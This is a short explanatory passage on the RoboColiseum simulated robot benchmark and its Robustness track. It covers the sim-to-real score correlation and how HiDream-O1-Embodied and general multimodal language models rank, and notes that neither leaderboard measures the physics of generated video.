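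RoboColiseum (Yin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) runs robot tasks in simulation. Its Robustness track keeps the goal the same but changes the background, lighting, camera, image quality, robot's starting position or wording of the instruction. For example, a robot that can pick up a cup in good light should still be able to do so with a noisy camera. The simulation appears realistic enough for this purpose, since simulated and real scores had a correlation of 0.97 across 22 combinations of robot and task.

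A model can score high on this track without being able to generate video. *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (2026) reports that general multimodal language models also do well on robustness, but less well on handling objects. HiDream-O1-Embodied placed first on this track but tied for seventh on the NVIDIA leaderboard, which uses other tasks, completing 479 of 1,200 attempts (39.9%).

NVIDIA lists it as a vision-language-action model with 6 billion parameters, which takes in images and instructions and outputs movements. Both leaderboards score what the robot does with those movements, so neither result involves a generated clip whose physics could be measured, for example by timing a falling ball.
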